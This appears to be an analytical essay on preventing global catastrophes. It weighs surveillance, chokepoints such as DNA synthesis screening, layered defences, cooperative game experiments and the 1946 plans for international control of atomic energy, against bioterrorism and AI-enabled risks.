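An authority could try to find willing people before they act. Suppose it screens everybody once, correctly identifying all 8,000 of them but wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would then flag 8 million innocent people, and only about one suspect in 1,000 would be dangerous. Since only 80 of the 8,000 would try anything that year, there would be 100,000 innocent suspects for every attempt.

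Real-time surveillance would repeat the test constantly. If the test ran every day and its errors were independent, it would flag about 31 per cent of humanity at least once within a year. If clearing each suspect took one officer one day, 8 million officers would have to be on duty every day.

A second, independent check with the same false-alarm rate would reduce the 8 million innocent suspects to 8,000, so that half of the remaining suspects were dangerous. But if each check missed 1 per cent of the people willing to attack, both checks would flag only about 98 per cent of them, and in the example a catastrophe would still happen about every six years. Setting the checks to flag more people would catch more attackers, but it would also increase the false alarms again.

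Among 20,000 people with access, the original screen would flag 20 innocent people. The ratio of innocent to dangerous suspects is no better than before, but an employer or a licensing body could talk to all 20. Limiting access lowers the interception rate needed and makes screening far less oppressive.

### What published models assume

The other inputs are at least as uncertain as Bostrom's figure of one in a million. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a simpler version of the same calculation. If E people or governments are able to end civilisation, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, on purpose or by accident, then the probability that civilisation survives y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y. The median survival time is therefore about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

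Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology could raise it, he counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found over 1.5 million, almost 180,000 of whom had written at least five. He claims only that a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000, not that these people could end civilisation. If P were then one in 10 million, the risk would reach 1 per cent in about ten years.

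The worked example assumes that each person with access has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe each year before interception. Sotos considers a rate that low "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". At his rate of one in 10 million, the risk from 20,000 people over a century rises from 0.2 per cent to 18 per cent, and the authorities would have to intercept 95 per cent of otherwise successful attempts. Limiting access still helps greatly, but whether it is enough on its own depends on how likely each person with access is to cause a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

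How reliable prevention must be also depends on which disaster it is meant to prevent. Sotos cites a 2013 model by Cooper in which each of 10 billion people has a one-in-10-million chance a year of releasing a disease that kills half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average, but he counted only extinction, which he defined as a population below 4,000. Attacks in his model would begin at a rate of about 1,000 a year, so a catastrophe by Bostrom's threshold would come almost at once.

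Righetti (2025), a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has tried harder to ground the inputs in evidence. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, he uses case studies, interviews and forecasts to estimate the chance that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. His central estimate is 0.15 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. He estimates that this would rise to about 1 per cent, with a range from 0.15 to 13 per cent, if AI enabled many more science graduates to make viruses and also helped attackers plan, and nobody added safeguards. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1 and 0.6 per cent respectively.

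A constant risk of 0.15 per cent a year comes to about 14 per cent over a century. However, Righetti's central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, far below Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion, so the risk of a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense must be lower. Righetti also assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are about 30 times as likely to try to cause such an epidemic as people in his least trained group. If he is right, allowing only specialists access would help less than a simple headcount suggests.

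### Amateurs or well-equipped attackers?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They model an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In their model, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest step limits all actors the most.

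A technology that removes steps from an attack can mean that prevention requires watching the public rather than a few organisations. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert team has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, an amateur has a 30 per cent chance, and there are 1,000 amateurs for every expert team. If the attack takes ten steps, a successful one is about 59 times as likely to come from an expert team as from an amateur. If it takes only two, it is over 100 times as likely to come from an amateur.

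Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks this won't happen with the worst biological weapons. He argues that nobody can calculate from a new organism's design how it will spread outside the lab, and that finding out is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who mean to do harm could manage it, and that their programmes would be large enough for intelligence agencies to detect. He therefore prefers intelligence gathering to controls on the many people who work in biotechnology.

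If Montague is right, the minimum sufficient power against this threat is much smaller than Bostrom's Panopticon suggests, because the authorities need to find only a few large projects. But his argument is theoretical. He says he made it without empirical data, and he gives no measurement to support his estimate of the difficulty. He also says Sandberg and Nelson conclude that weak actors make up most of the danger, but their abstract says this depends on how many steps remain.

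The best-equipped attackers could be states. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how the Soviet bioweapons programme made diseases more virulent and harder to treat. The paper reports no evidence that any state tried to build a biological weapon that threatened humanity's existence, but warns that deterrence could give states a reason to do so.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group that tried to build such weapons. On 20 March 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. It had also tried repeatedly to cause mass deaths with biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), examines the cult's chemical and biological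 programmes with the help of key insiders.

The cult was willing to cause a catastrophe. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should bring on the apocalypse, and they kept trying after repeated failures. About a dozen members of his inner circle personally carried out the crimes. They made up roughly one in 10 million of Japan's population at the time, a tenth of Bostrom's guess, but this count includes only people who had found a group, acted and been caught.

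The case also undermines the assumption that willing people act independently. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how Aum began as a yoga studio and gradually turned violent. Each crime made the next one easier and leaving the group harder. The group partly created its members' willingness, and it pooled their money and skills.

Aum's obstacle, at least in biology, was a lack of competence. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons, and put a man who had done doctoral work in virology in charge of the biological programme, yet its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Bleek thinks the cult would probably have failed at several later stages even if it had overcome its first difficulties. But he blames its bungling as much as the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept.

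Ordinary policing might have stopped Aum. Members had already murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby. After the police arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, the cult temporarily dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell during one of its biological attacks, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground. The authorities had plenty of warning without requiring people to wear surveillance cameras. But a single person working with a simple recipe might leave almost none of the traces that a large group does.

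Experts have often predicted worse attacks than have occurred. Righetti cites a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, senior figures in the United States forecast a terrorist attack with mass casualties within five or ten years. No terrorist has since caused mass deaths with a biological or nuclear weapon.

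Bioterrorism may have been rare because few people want to attempt it, or because many want to but can't. The record fits both explanations, because it shows only the combined effect of willingness and ability. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours the view that technical limits are the main reason, in which case easier technology would enable many more people to attempt attacks. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity: Challenging the "Myths"* counts among those myths the idea that amateur biologists are creating knowledge and tools that terrorists could use. It traces the worry to a 2003 article announcing that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". The forecast's age is a reason to distrust its timing, but it does not show that the technical barriers will last.

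### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine, skill or supplier that a dangerous activity requires. Controlling one limits how many people have access, which reduces the need to watch everyone else. In biology, the most discussed chokepoint is DNA synthesis. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. The authorities then need power over a limited number of suppliers, which look for suspicious orders instead of monitoring people in general.

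The share of suppliers that screen their orders matters more than how well the average screen performs. If nine-tenths of suppliers screen and catch 95 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random faces about an 86 per cent chance of detection, but one who knows which companies do not screen faces almost none. Voluntary screening may therefore do little against a determined attacker, even if most companies are conscientious, and the rules have to reach every country with suppliers.

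The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays on how to stop AI from concentrating power, describes DNA synthesis screening as a voluntary standard that mostly covers known pathogens. It recommends that governments require checks on customers and that AI be used to assess whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic. Bostrom's proposal to leave DNA synthesis to a few monitored companies would preserve this chokepoint as synthesis machines become cheaper, but it would also concentrate control over an ordinary research tool.

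Controlling a chokepoint can still require a lot of authority. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists what it took to limit the spread of nuclear weapons: an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts were somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Computing hardware may be a similar chokepoint for AI.

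### Defence and the time to prepare it

Defences can lower the chance that an attack succeeds, or limit the harm if it does. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considers them more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep most people from getting powerful AI, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She proposes that society use "adaptation buffers". According to *Helen Toner*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, a new AI capability is usually very expensive when first demonstrated. The buffer is the time society has to prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widespread.

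Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how fast access spreads and how fast defences improve. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people can use a dangerous capability at first, and the number grows tenfold every two years. With the worked example's other figures, the risk stays tolerable without interception until about 100,000 people have access, which takes 17 months. After that, defences must cut an attack's chance of success tenfold every two years to keep up. If they improve more slowly, the authorities must intercept more attacks or delay the spread of access. Even a modest delay could therefore help considerably, even if permanent control is impossible.

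*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) makes the related argument that adaptation should complement efforts to change what AI systems can do. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has called for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power.

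The Intelligence Curse borrows from both. It warns that a disaster, or even a near miss, could lead governments to seize powers and never give them back, so it treats defence as a way to protect liberty. Against pandemics, it proposes monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light and distributing vaccines faster. It also calls for governments to fund large crash programmes and ban research that creates pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. This plan needs capable governments, but not a single authority over all of them.

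In the Swiss cheese model, layers of protection are like slices of cheese whose holes rarely line up. If five layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks independently, one attack in 100,000 gets through. Together the layers meet the 99.999 per cent requirement, although no single layer comes close to it.

The assumption that the layers fail independently is demanding. If one attack in 1,000 were of a kind that none of the five layers could stop, the risk over a century in the worked example would jump from 0.8 per cent to about 55 per cent. Adding a sixth layer that also couldn't stop those attacks would hardly help. A measure that fails for different reasons would be better, even if it were less effective on average.

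### Does the attacker need only one gap?

Critics of the defensive approach object that defenders must close every gap, while an attacker can put everything into the weakest one. Releasing two diseases at once may cost far less than preparing for both. Defenders must also spend more with every new kind of weapon, and they don't know which ones to expect. Sotos similarly argues that if a million different biological attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilisation could remain exposed for a million years. Testing a cure and making perhaps billions of doses could also take longer than the disease needs to take hold.

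Each attack is a chain of steps, and the objection overlooks that an attacker must complete all of them while a defender needs to block only one. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, accordingly recommends a range of measures at different points in the process. Whether the defender's advantage within a chain outweighs the attacker's advantage of choosing among chains depends on how many different chains there are and how many steps each involves.

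Some defences also protect against many attacks at once. Clean indoor air works against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, so defenders don't need a separate defence for each of Sotos's million attacks. Defences that keep outbreaks small may also be enough, because an attack that kills thousands, though terrible, is not a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

The objection applies to surveillance as well. A world police force would also have to cover everyone, because leaving out even a country of 100,000 people could be enough for prevention to fail. Defences can be useful with much less complete coverage. If they protected 90 per cent of humanity, a disease that killed everyone else would kill 10 per cent of the world's population, which is below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent, though it could still cause an economic collapse that met his other threshold. A country that cleans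 its air also gains some protection even if its neighbours do nothing, so governments have a reason to act without a world authority compelling them.

These replies are strongest against disease. They are much weaker against nuclear weapons, because an attacker can build more missiles, or hide a bomb in a shipping container, for far less than it costs to intercept them. Defence therefore does little to lower a nuclear attack's chance of success, and the main protection is to keep the number of people with access to the weapons very small.

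## When do groups avert a shared disaster without a central enforcer?

A country that cleans its indoor air gets much of the benefit itself, but many other protections help everyone, including countries that contribute nothing. Economists call these public goods. How far countries must be forced to contribute to them depends on how their separate efforts combine.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

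In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that individual efforts can combine to protect a group, and Scott Barrett later applied them to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 6 and 2. Everyone gets 10 units of protection if only the best effort matters, 18 if efforts add up, and 2 if the weakest effort sets the level.

Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best single effort, because one successful mission saves the whole planet. A rich country might well pay for the mission alone, since its own survival is worth more than the cost. A central enforcer would add little, although countries might still argue over who should pay.

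Slowing climate change depends on countries' combined efforts. Each country's emissions cuts help every other country a little, so each would rather leave the work to the rest. The case for compulsion looks strongest here.

Eradicating a disease such as smallpox depends on the country that controls it least well, because the virus can spread again from any country where it survives. A country has good reason to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs, but some may be unable or unwilling. If a country is merely poor, money and doctors may be enough, so force becomes an issue only if it refuses.

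Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, in which countries benefit each other by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Much of catastrophe prevention is restraint, and it resembles the weakest-member case whenever a single violation could cause the disaster.

One threat can involve several of these cases. In a pandemic, a vaccine from one laboratory can serve everyone, but the supply of doses depends on many factories' combined output, and the disease can keep returning from whichever country controls it worst. An authority that must compel countries to do one of these tasks may not need power over the other tasks.

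### Agreements that enforce themselves

An agreement is self-enforcing when each party gains by keeping it, so no higher authority has to compel them to. Barrett counts a treaty as self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that acts alone loses 3. If all ten act, each gains 10 × 2 − 5 = 15.

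Suppose also that treaty members cut emissions only when doing so benefits them as a group. With three members, each gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. If one left, the other two would stop cutting because they would each lose 1 by continuing. The country that left would then gain nothing, so it stays. A fourth country would gain 3 by joining but already gains 6 as an outsider, so it doesn't join. The treaty stops at three members, and the ten countries together gain 45 instead of the 150 they would gain if they all cut emissions.

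If cutting emissions cost 19 instead of 5, all ten countries would join, because a treaty with nine members would no longer be worthwhile. But each would gain only 1. Barrett found that in models like this one, a treaty attracts many members only when cooperation brings little gain.

Trade sanctions can change that. A country will want to join if it would lose more from trade restrictions than it would gain by free riding, provided it can count on the others to join (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*). In the example with a cost of 5, suppose all members cut their emissions and refuse to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 1 for each member.

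| Other countries in the treaty | Payoff from staying out, no sanctions | Payoff from staying out, with sanctions | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 15 |

Without sanctions, a country is always better off by 3 if it stays out. With sanctions, it is better off joining once more than three others have joined, so either nobody joins or everybody does. The treaty can steer countries towards the better outcome by taking effect only after five have ratified it, because then no country risks bearing the cost almost alone.

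The table leaves out what members lose by refusing to trade with outsiders. If each member also loses 1 for each outsider, a country gains by joining only when more than six others have joined. Once every country is a member, members lose nothing from the sanctions because there is nobody left to boycott.

Barrett and Dannenberg credit trade restrictions with enforcing the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They also describe a gentler method, a technical standard that becomes more valuable to each country as others adopt it. The MARPOL treaty used this method to reduce oil releases from tankers. Neither method needs a world authority, but sanctions work only if members know who is complying and countries outside the treaty value trade with them. If a country expected to gain 20 units by keeping a decisive weapon that a treaty banned, a boycott that did it at most 9 units of harm would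 not persuade it to give the weapon up.

### Promises and fines in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes argued that agreements are only words unless somebody has the power to enforce them. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this idea in experiments that let players make agreements, fine one another, or do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) reviews this line of experiments.

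Players in groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool, which represented a resource such as a fishery. The safe investment paid 5 cents a token. If the group put X tokens into the pool, it returned 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the players shared in proportion to what each had put in. The group earned most when X was 36. But a self-interested player ignores most of the harm that an extra token does to the others, so theory predicts that each will put in 8, making 64 in total. In the version with 10 tokens each, putting in 64 instead of 36 cuts a player's earnings from 91 cents a round to 66.

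The players had either 10 or 25 tokens a round, for 20 to 30 rounds. The results below give the gain from using the pool, beyond the safe return, as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Rules | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 37% | −3% |
| Discussion before each round | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fines without discussion | – | 39%, before fees and fines |
| One discussion, then fines | – | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
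| Players agree on their own limits and fines | – | 93% |

Talking made a large difference even though nothing bound the players to their promises. Players broke their promises in only 5 per cent of cases with 10 tokens and 13 per cent with 25. They couldn't see who had cheated, but they scolded the unknown cheat, and this often kept cheating in check.

Fines alone achieved almost nothing, because the cost of punishment cancelled out the gains. Players paid 5 to 20 cents to impose a fine of 10 to 80 cents, and some players who were fined took revenge on the people they suspected of fining them. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting players punish each other didn't increase cooperation, whether or not they could make agreements, and that the agreements helped considerably more.

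The 93 per cent figure needs more caution. It comes from four groups of experienced players who chose to set up their own system of fines. Two other groups had the same opportunity but didn't take it, and they reached only 56 per cent. The groups that agreed on rules may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

Weak outside enforcement can work less well than letting people talk with no enforcement. In 2000, Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar game with villagers in Colombia who used local forests. Players in five villages could talk to each other. In five other villages, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit on harvesting and gave each player a one-in-16 chance of inspection every round. These villagers harvested more than those who could talk. Stricter inspection might have reversed the result, but governments with large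 forests and few staff can't always provide it.

### Known and unknown thresholds

In Ostrom's game, overuse made the players poorer but didn't ruin them. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game that comes closer to a catastrophe. Six players started with €40 each and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, each player kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, the players lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

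Whether cooperation pays depends on the chance of loss. If everyone contributes a fair share of €20, each player keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of €4 when the chance of loss is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Cooperation clearly pays only at 90 per cent, so the groups that missed the target at 50 or 10 per cent were not necessarily making a mistake. Even at 90 per cent, only about half of the groups reached the target.

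Inequality makes the burden less fair. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version and compared it with games in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Effort was unfairly distributed in the unequal games. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, which used the same type of game, also reported that poorer players contributed disproportionately.

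Barrett and Dannenberg added communication and tested what happens when nobody knows the exact threshold for disaster. Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought gave each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each player lost about €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

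When the group knew that it needed 150 chips, each member's fair share was 15. Those chips cost €6, which was well worth paying to avoid losing €15. Nine in ten groups avoided the disaster across two versions, one with a fixed loss of €15 and one in which the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups less likely to avoid the disaster.

In the other two versions, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and all 20 groups suffered the disaster. Sixteen bought so few chips that it was certain, and the other four faced a risk of at least 80 per cent. Groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as when they knew the threshold, even though they proposed higher targets. Most players bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

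The incentives explain the collapse. Within the uncertain range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to every player. Adding the usual €0.05 makes the chip worth €0.20 to each player and €2 to the group, so at a price of €1 it is worth buying for the group but not for any individual. But when the threshold is known, a missing chip can cost every player €15.

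So uncertainty need not disappear. With these payoffs, buying the last expensive chip is worthwhile for an individual only if the uncertain range is narrower than about 16 chips, rather than 100. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) found that behaviour did change sharply at such a dividing line. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow and almost never when it was wide.

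This makes voluntary pledges less promising against most catastrophes, because nobody knows exactly how much warming, how many warheads or how many risky experiments civilisation can survive. There may also be no threshold, with the risk falling steadily as people do more to prevent it. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) showed mathematically that the way risk falls as contributions rise can determine whether cooperation is feasible. A steady decline tempts governments to leave the effort to others, much as an unknown threshold does, because each contribution makes only a small difference. Better science might reveal a threshold if one exists, but otherwise governments would need to change the incentives another way, such as through trade sanctions.

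### The case for many centres of authority

Polycentric governance is rule by many overlapping decision-making centres, none of which controls the rest. Ostrom argued for it because people who design rules can't know in advance which ones will work. If many communities try different rules, they can learn from one another. Local users also know more about a fishery or forest than distant officials do, and they have more reason to watch it.

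Her evidence came from the field as well as the laboratory. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, but lacked the money and staff to monitor them. Local restrictions lost their legal force, and in practice anyone could take what they liked. A study of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that farmers who managed crude systems of mud, rock and timber got higher yields than farmers served by modern concrete systems that national agencies ran.

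Ostrom thought local groups couldn't manage everything, and wanted larger bodies to resolve conflicts, produce scientific knowledge, check on local systems and regulate resources that are more global in scale. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay about governing AI, gives an example from around Valencia, Spain, where farmers' associations share out the water in each canal and a tribunal that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between them.

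Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people building AI, wants doctors, universities and other expert communities to govern AI in their own fields. In its essay, it rejects a single framework for all of AI but accepts that local rule needs some central support. States would have to act, perhaps together, to protect the most advanced models from theft and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One reader doubted that expert communities would behave like Ostrom's farmers, who wanted to preserve what they used. Taxi drivers asked to judge the safety of self-driving cars, for example, might simply want to protect their jobs.

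Local institutions also promoted cooperation better than global ones in a theoretical model from *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (2013), by Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco. Members of a population meet in small groups, each of which must collect enough contributions or risk losing everything. Players can contribute, refuse, or contribute and pay for an institution that fines those who refuse. They tend to copy whoever is doing better. A local institution needs enough supporters within one group, while a global one needs enough in the whole population. Local institutions produced widespread cooperation, especially when players thought the risk was low, but global ones increased cooperation only slightly.

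The model helps explain why small clubs of countries might start cooperating sooner than the whole world. But each group in the model faces its own disaster, so when one group fails, the others survive and can copy someone more successful.

The same assumption limits Ostrom's argument for experimenting with different rules. Suppose 20 regions each choose their own rules, and each region has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing. If they manage separate fisheries, they will lose one fishery on average and almost certainly keep most of them. If they regulate laboratories that could start a global pandemic, the chance that at least one region fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A single set of rules with the same 5 per cent chance of failure would make losing every fishery much more likely but a pandemic much less likely. Variety is therefore dangerous when a single failure harms everyone,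 unless the regions' controls overlap so that one can catch what another misses.

### How far do these results apply?

The laboratory stakes were tiny. Ostrom's players could expect less than a dollar a round, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave everyone an extra €20 so that nobody would lose money. Fear of real ruin might make people more careful, but larger stakes can also increase the temptation to cheat, as they did when Ostrom's players had 25 tokens instead of 10.

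The experimenters also did some of what a state does. They prevented players from stealing each other's money and collected every fine that one player imposed on another. Ostrom's farmers also lived under governments, even if those governments managed water badly. Nobody guarantees that a country will pay a fine imposed by its rivals. This objection applies less to Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, in which players kept non-binding pledges without any fines, but those players could still trust the experimenters to report everyone's contributions accurately.

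Small group size also helped. Groups of six to ten are a reasonable stand-in for talks among nuclear powers, but not for billions of individuals. *Covenants without the Sword?* compared prisons around the world and found that the size and make-up of the inmate population explain whether prisoners keep order through decentralised means, such as ostracism, or more centralised ones, such as gangs.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's games with a known threshold, two of the 200 players fell far short of their pledges, and each caused a group to fail. If every player has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing this and one is enough to cause failure, a group of ten succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A group of 200, roughly the number of the world's governments, would succeed only 13 per cent of the time. The other members can guard against this by contributing more than their share if the outcome depends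 on the group's total effort, but not if it depends on the weakest member's effort.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped because the more public-spirited players kept contributing even when their group had fallen behind. It had no effect on committed free riders.

The results apply best to climate change, since all countries emit greenhouse gases, their emissions are fairly visible, and severe warming would hurt nearly all of them. They are also useful for arms control among a few governments that would all lose from a war and can check what the others are doing. They are much less relevant to an arms race in which one side expects to win by striking first, because the players in these games could not profit from destroying one another.

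Advanced AI only partly fits these conditions. A few companies and governments lead its development, which makes agreement easier, but nobody knows at what point an AI system would become uncontrollable, and Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that voluntary limits fall short when such a threshold is uncertain. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that coordination on AI is harder than nuclear, chemical or biological arms control was, partly because compliance is harder to verify and civilian uses are harder to separate from military ones. The paper is preliminary and theoretical, and it adds no evidence for this claim.

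None of the experiments included a player who wanted the disaster to happen, so they are not evidence that promises, fines or trade sanctions would stop a lone attacker with an engineered virus. Those measures could still help persuade governments to police their own laboratories and suppliers, which is a separate task from catching the attacker.

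## Did nuclear weapons need the world authority that experts called for in 1946?

Nuclear weapons offer a rare test of the claim that only a world authority can prevent catastrophe, because leading experts made that claim in 1946, governments rejected their plan, and 80 years have passed. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, who chaired the group. After about seven weeks, the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which proposed what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

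### Why the experts rejected inspection

The consultants first tried to design a system in which countries would run their own atomic plants, promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. They unanimously concluded that this offered no prospect of security. Power and bomb programmes share most of their steps, since both need uranium and may need plants that produce plutonium or enriched uranium. An inspector would therefore have to find out what a plant's managers intended to do with its product.

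Thorough inspection would also take a huge staff. One diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need about 300 inspectors to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists wouldn't want such dreary work, and foreigners questioning workers of every rank would cause resentment in any country. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, and they couldn't look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, each country would suspect its rivals of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

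Barnard and colleagues proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should run the dangerous plants instead of national governments. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal from which reactors can make bomb material. It would also run the mines and refineries, operate every plant that made plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and generate power with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in a bomb. The Authority's own plants would have to produce about half of all atomic power.

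Ownership would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority's engineers would also learn a lot about each country's industry by running plants and advising licence holders, so they could do much of the inspecting as part of more interesting work. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might ask the International Court to request access.

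The Authority would have had far less power than a world government. It would have had an extremely intrusive role in one industry but almost no say in anything else, and the consultants wanted to give it as few functions as safety allowed. They could limit its role so precisely because a bomb requires uranium, which gave the problem what they called "definable boundaries". They wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if people could have made bombs from clay or iron.

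Some of the technical assumptions soon looked doubtful. The consultants thought that humanity might never reproduce the fusion reactions that power the sun, but the United States set off a fusion explosion in 1952. This did little to weaken their argument, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it. Doubts about denaturing mattered more. A press notice issued 12 days after the report's publication announced that leading bomb scientists had met to review how much safety denaturing provided (U.S. Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). The consultants had expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

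### Baruch, Gromyko and the veto

Byrnes chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. The consultants had said little about punishment. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) demanded swift and certain penalties for crimes such as making a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and insisted that none of the Security Council's five permanent members be able to veto them. He thought there would be no time to argue, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

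According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with the ban coming before the controls. Under his terms, according to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, and each government would punish its own offenders. In the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko called the American plan one-sided and said it would preserve a monopoly. He pointed out that countries had already banned poison gas and germ warfare, and that the Americans were making a ban on atomic weapons wait until a vast system of controls was ready.

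Whether disarmament or controls came first, one side would have been exposed. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have had only Soviet promises to rely on. If controls had come first, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own nuclear work while the Americans kept their bombs. OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, notes that the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and saw the bomb as protection against Soviet troops in Europe.

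The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote made no difference because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. It is also unclear whether a softer plan would have succeeded. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's files to show that he approved an offer of permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

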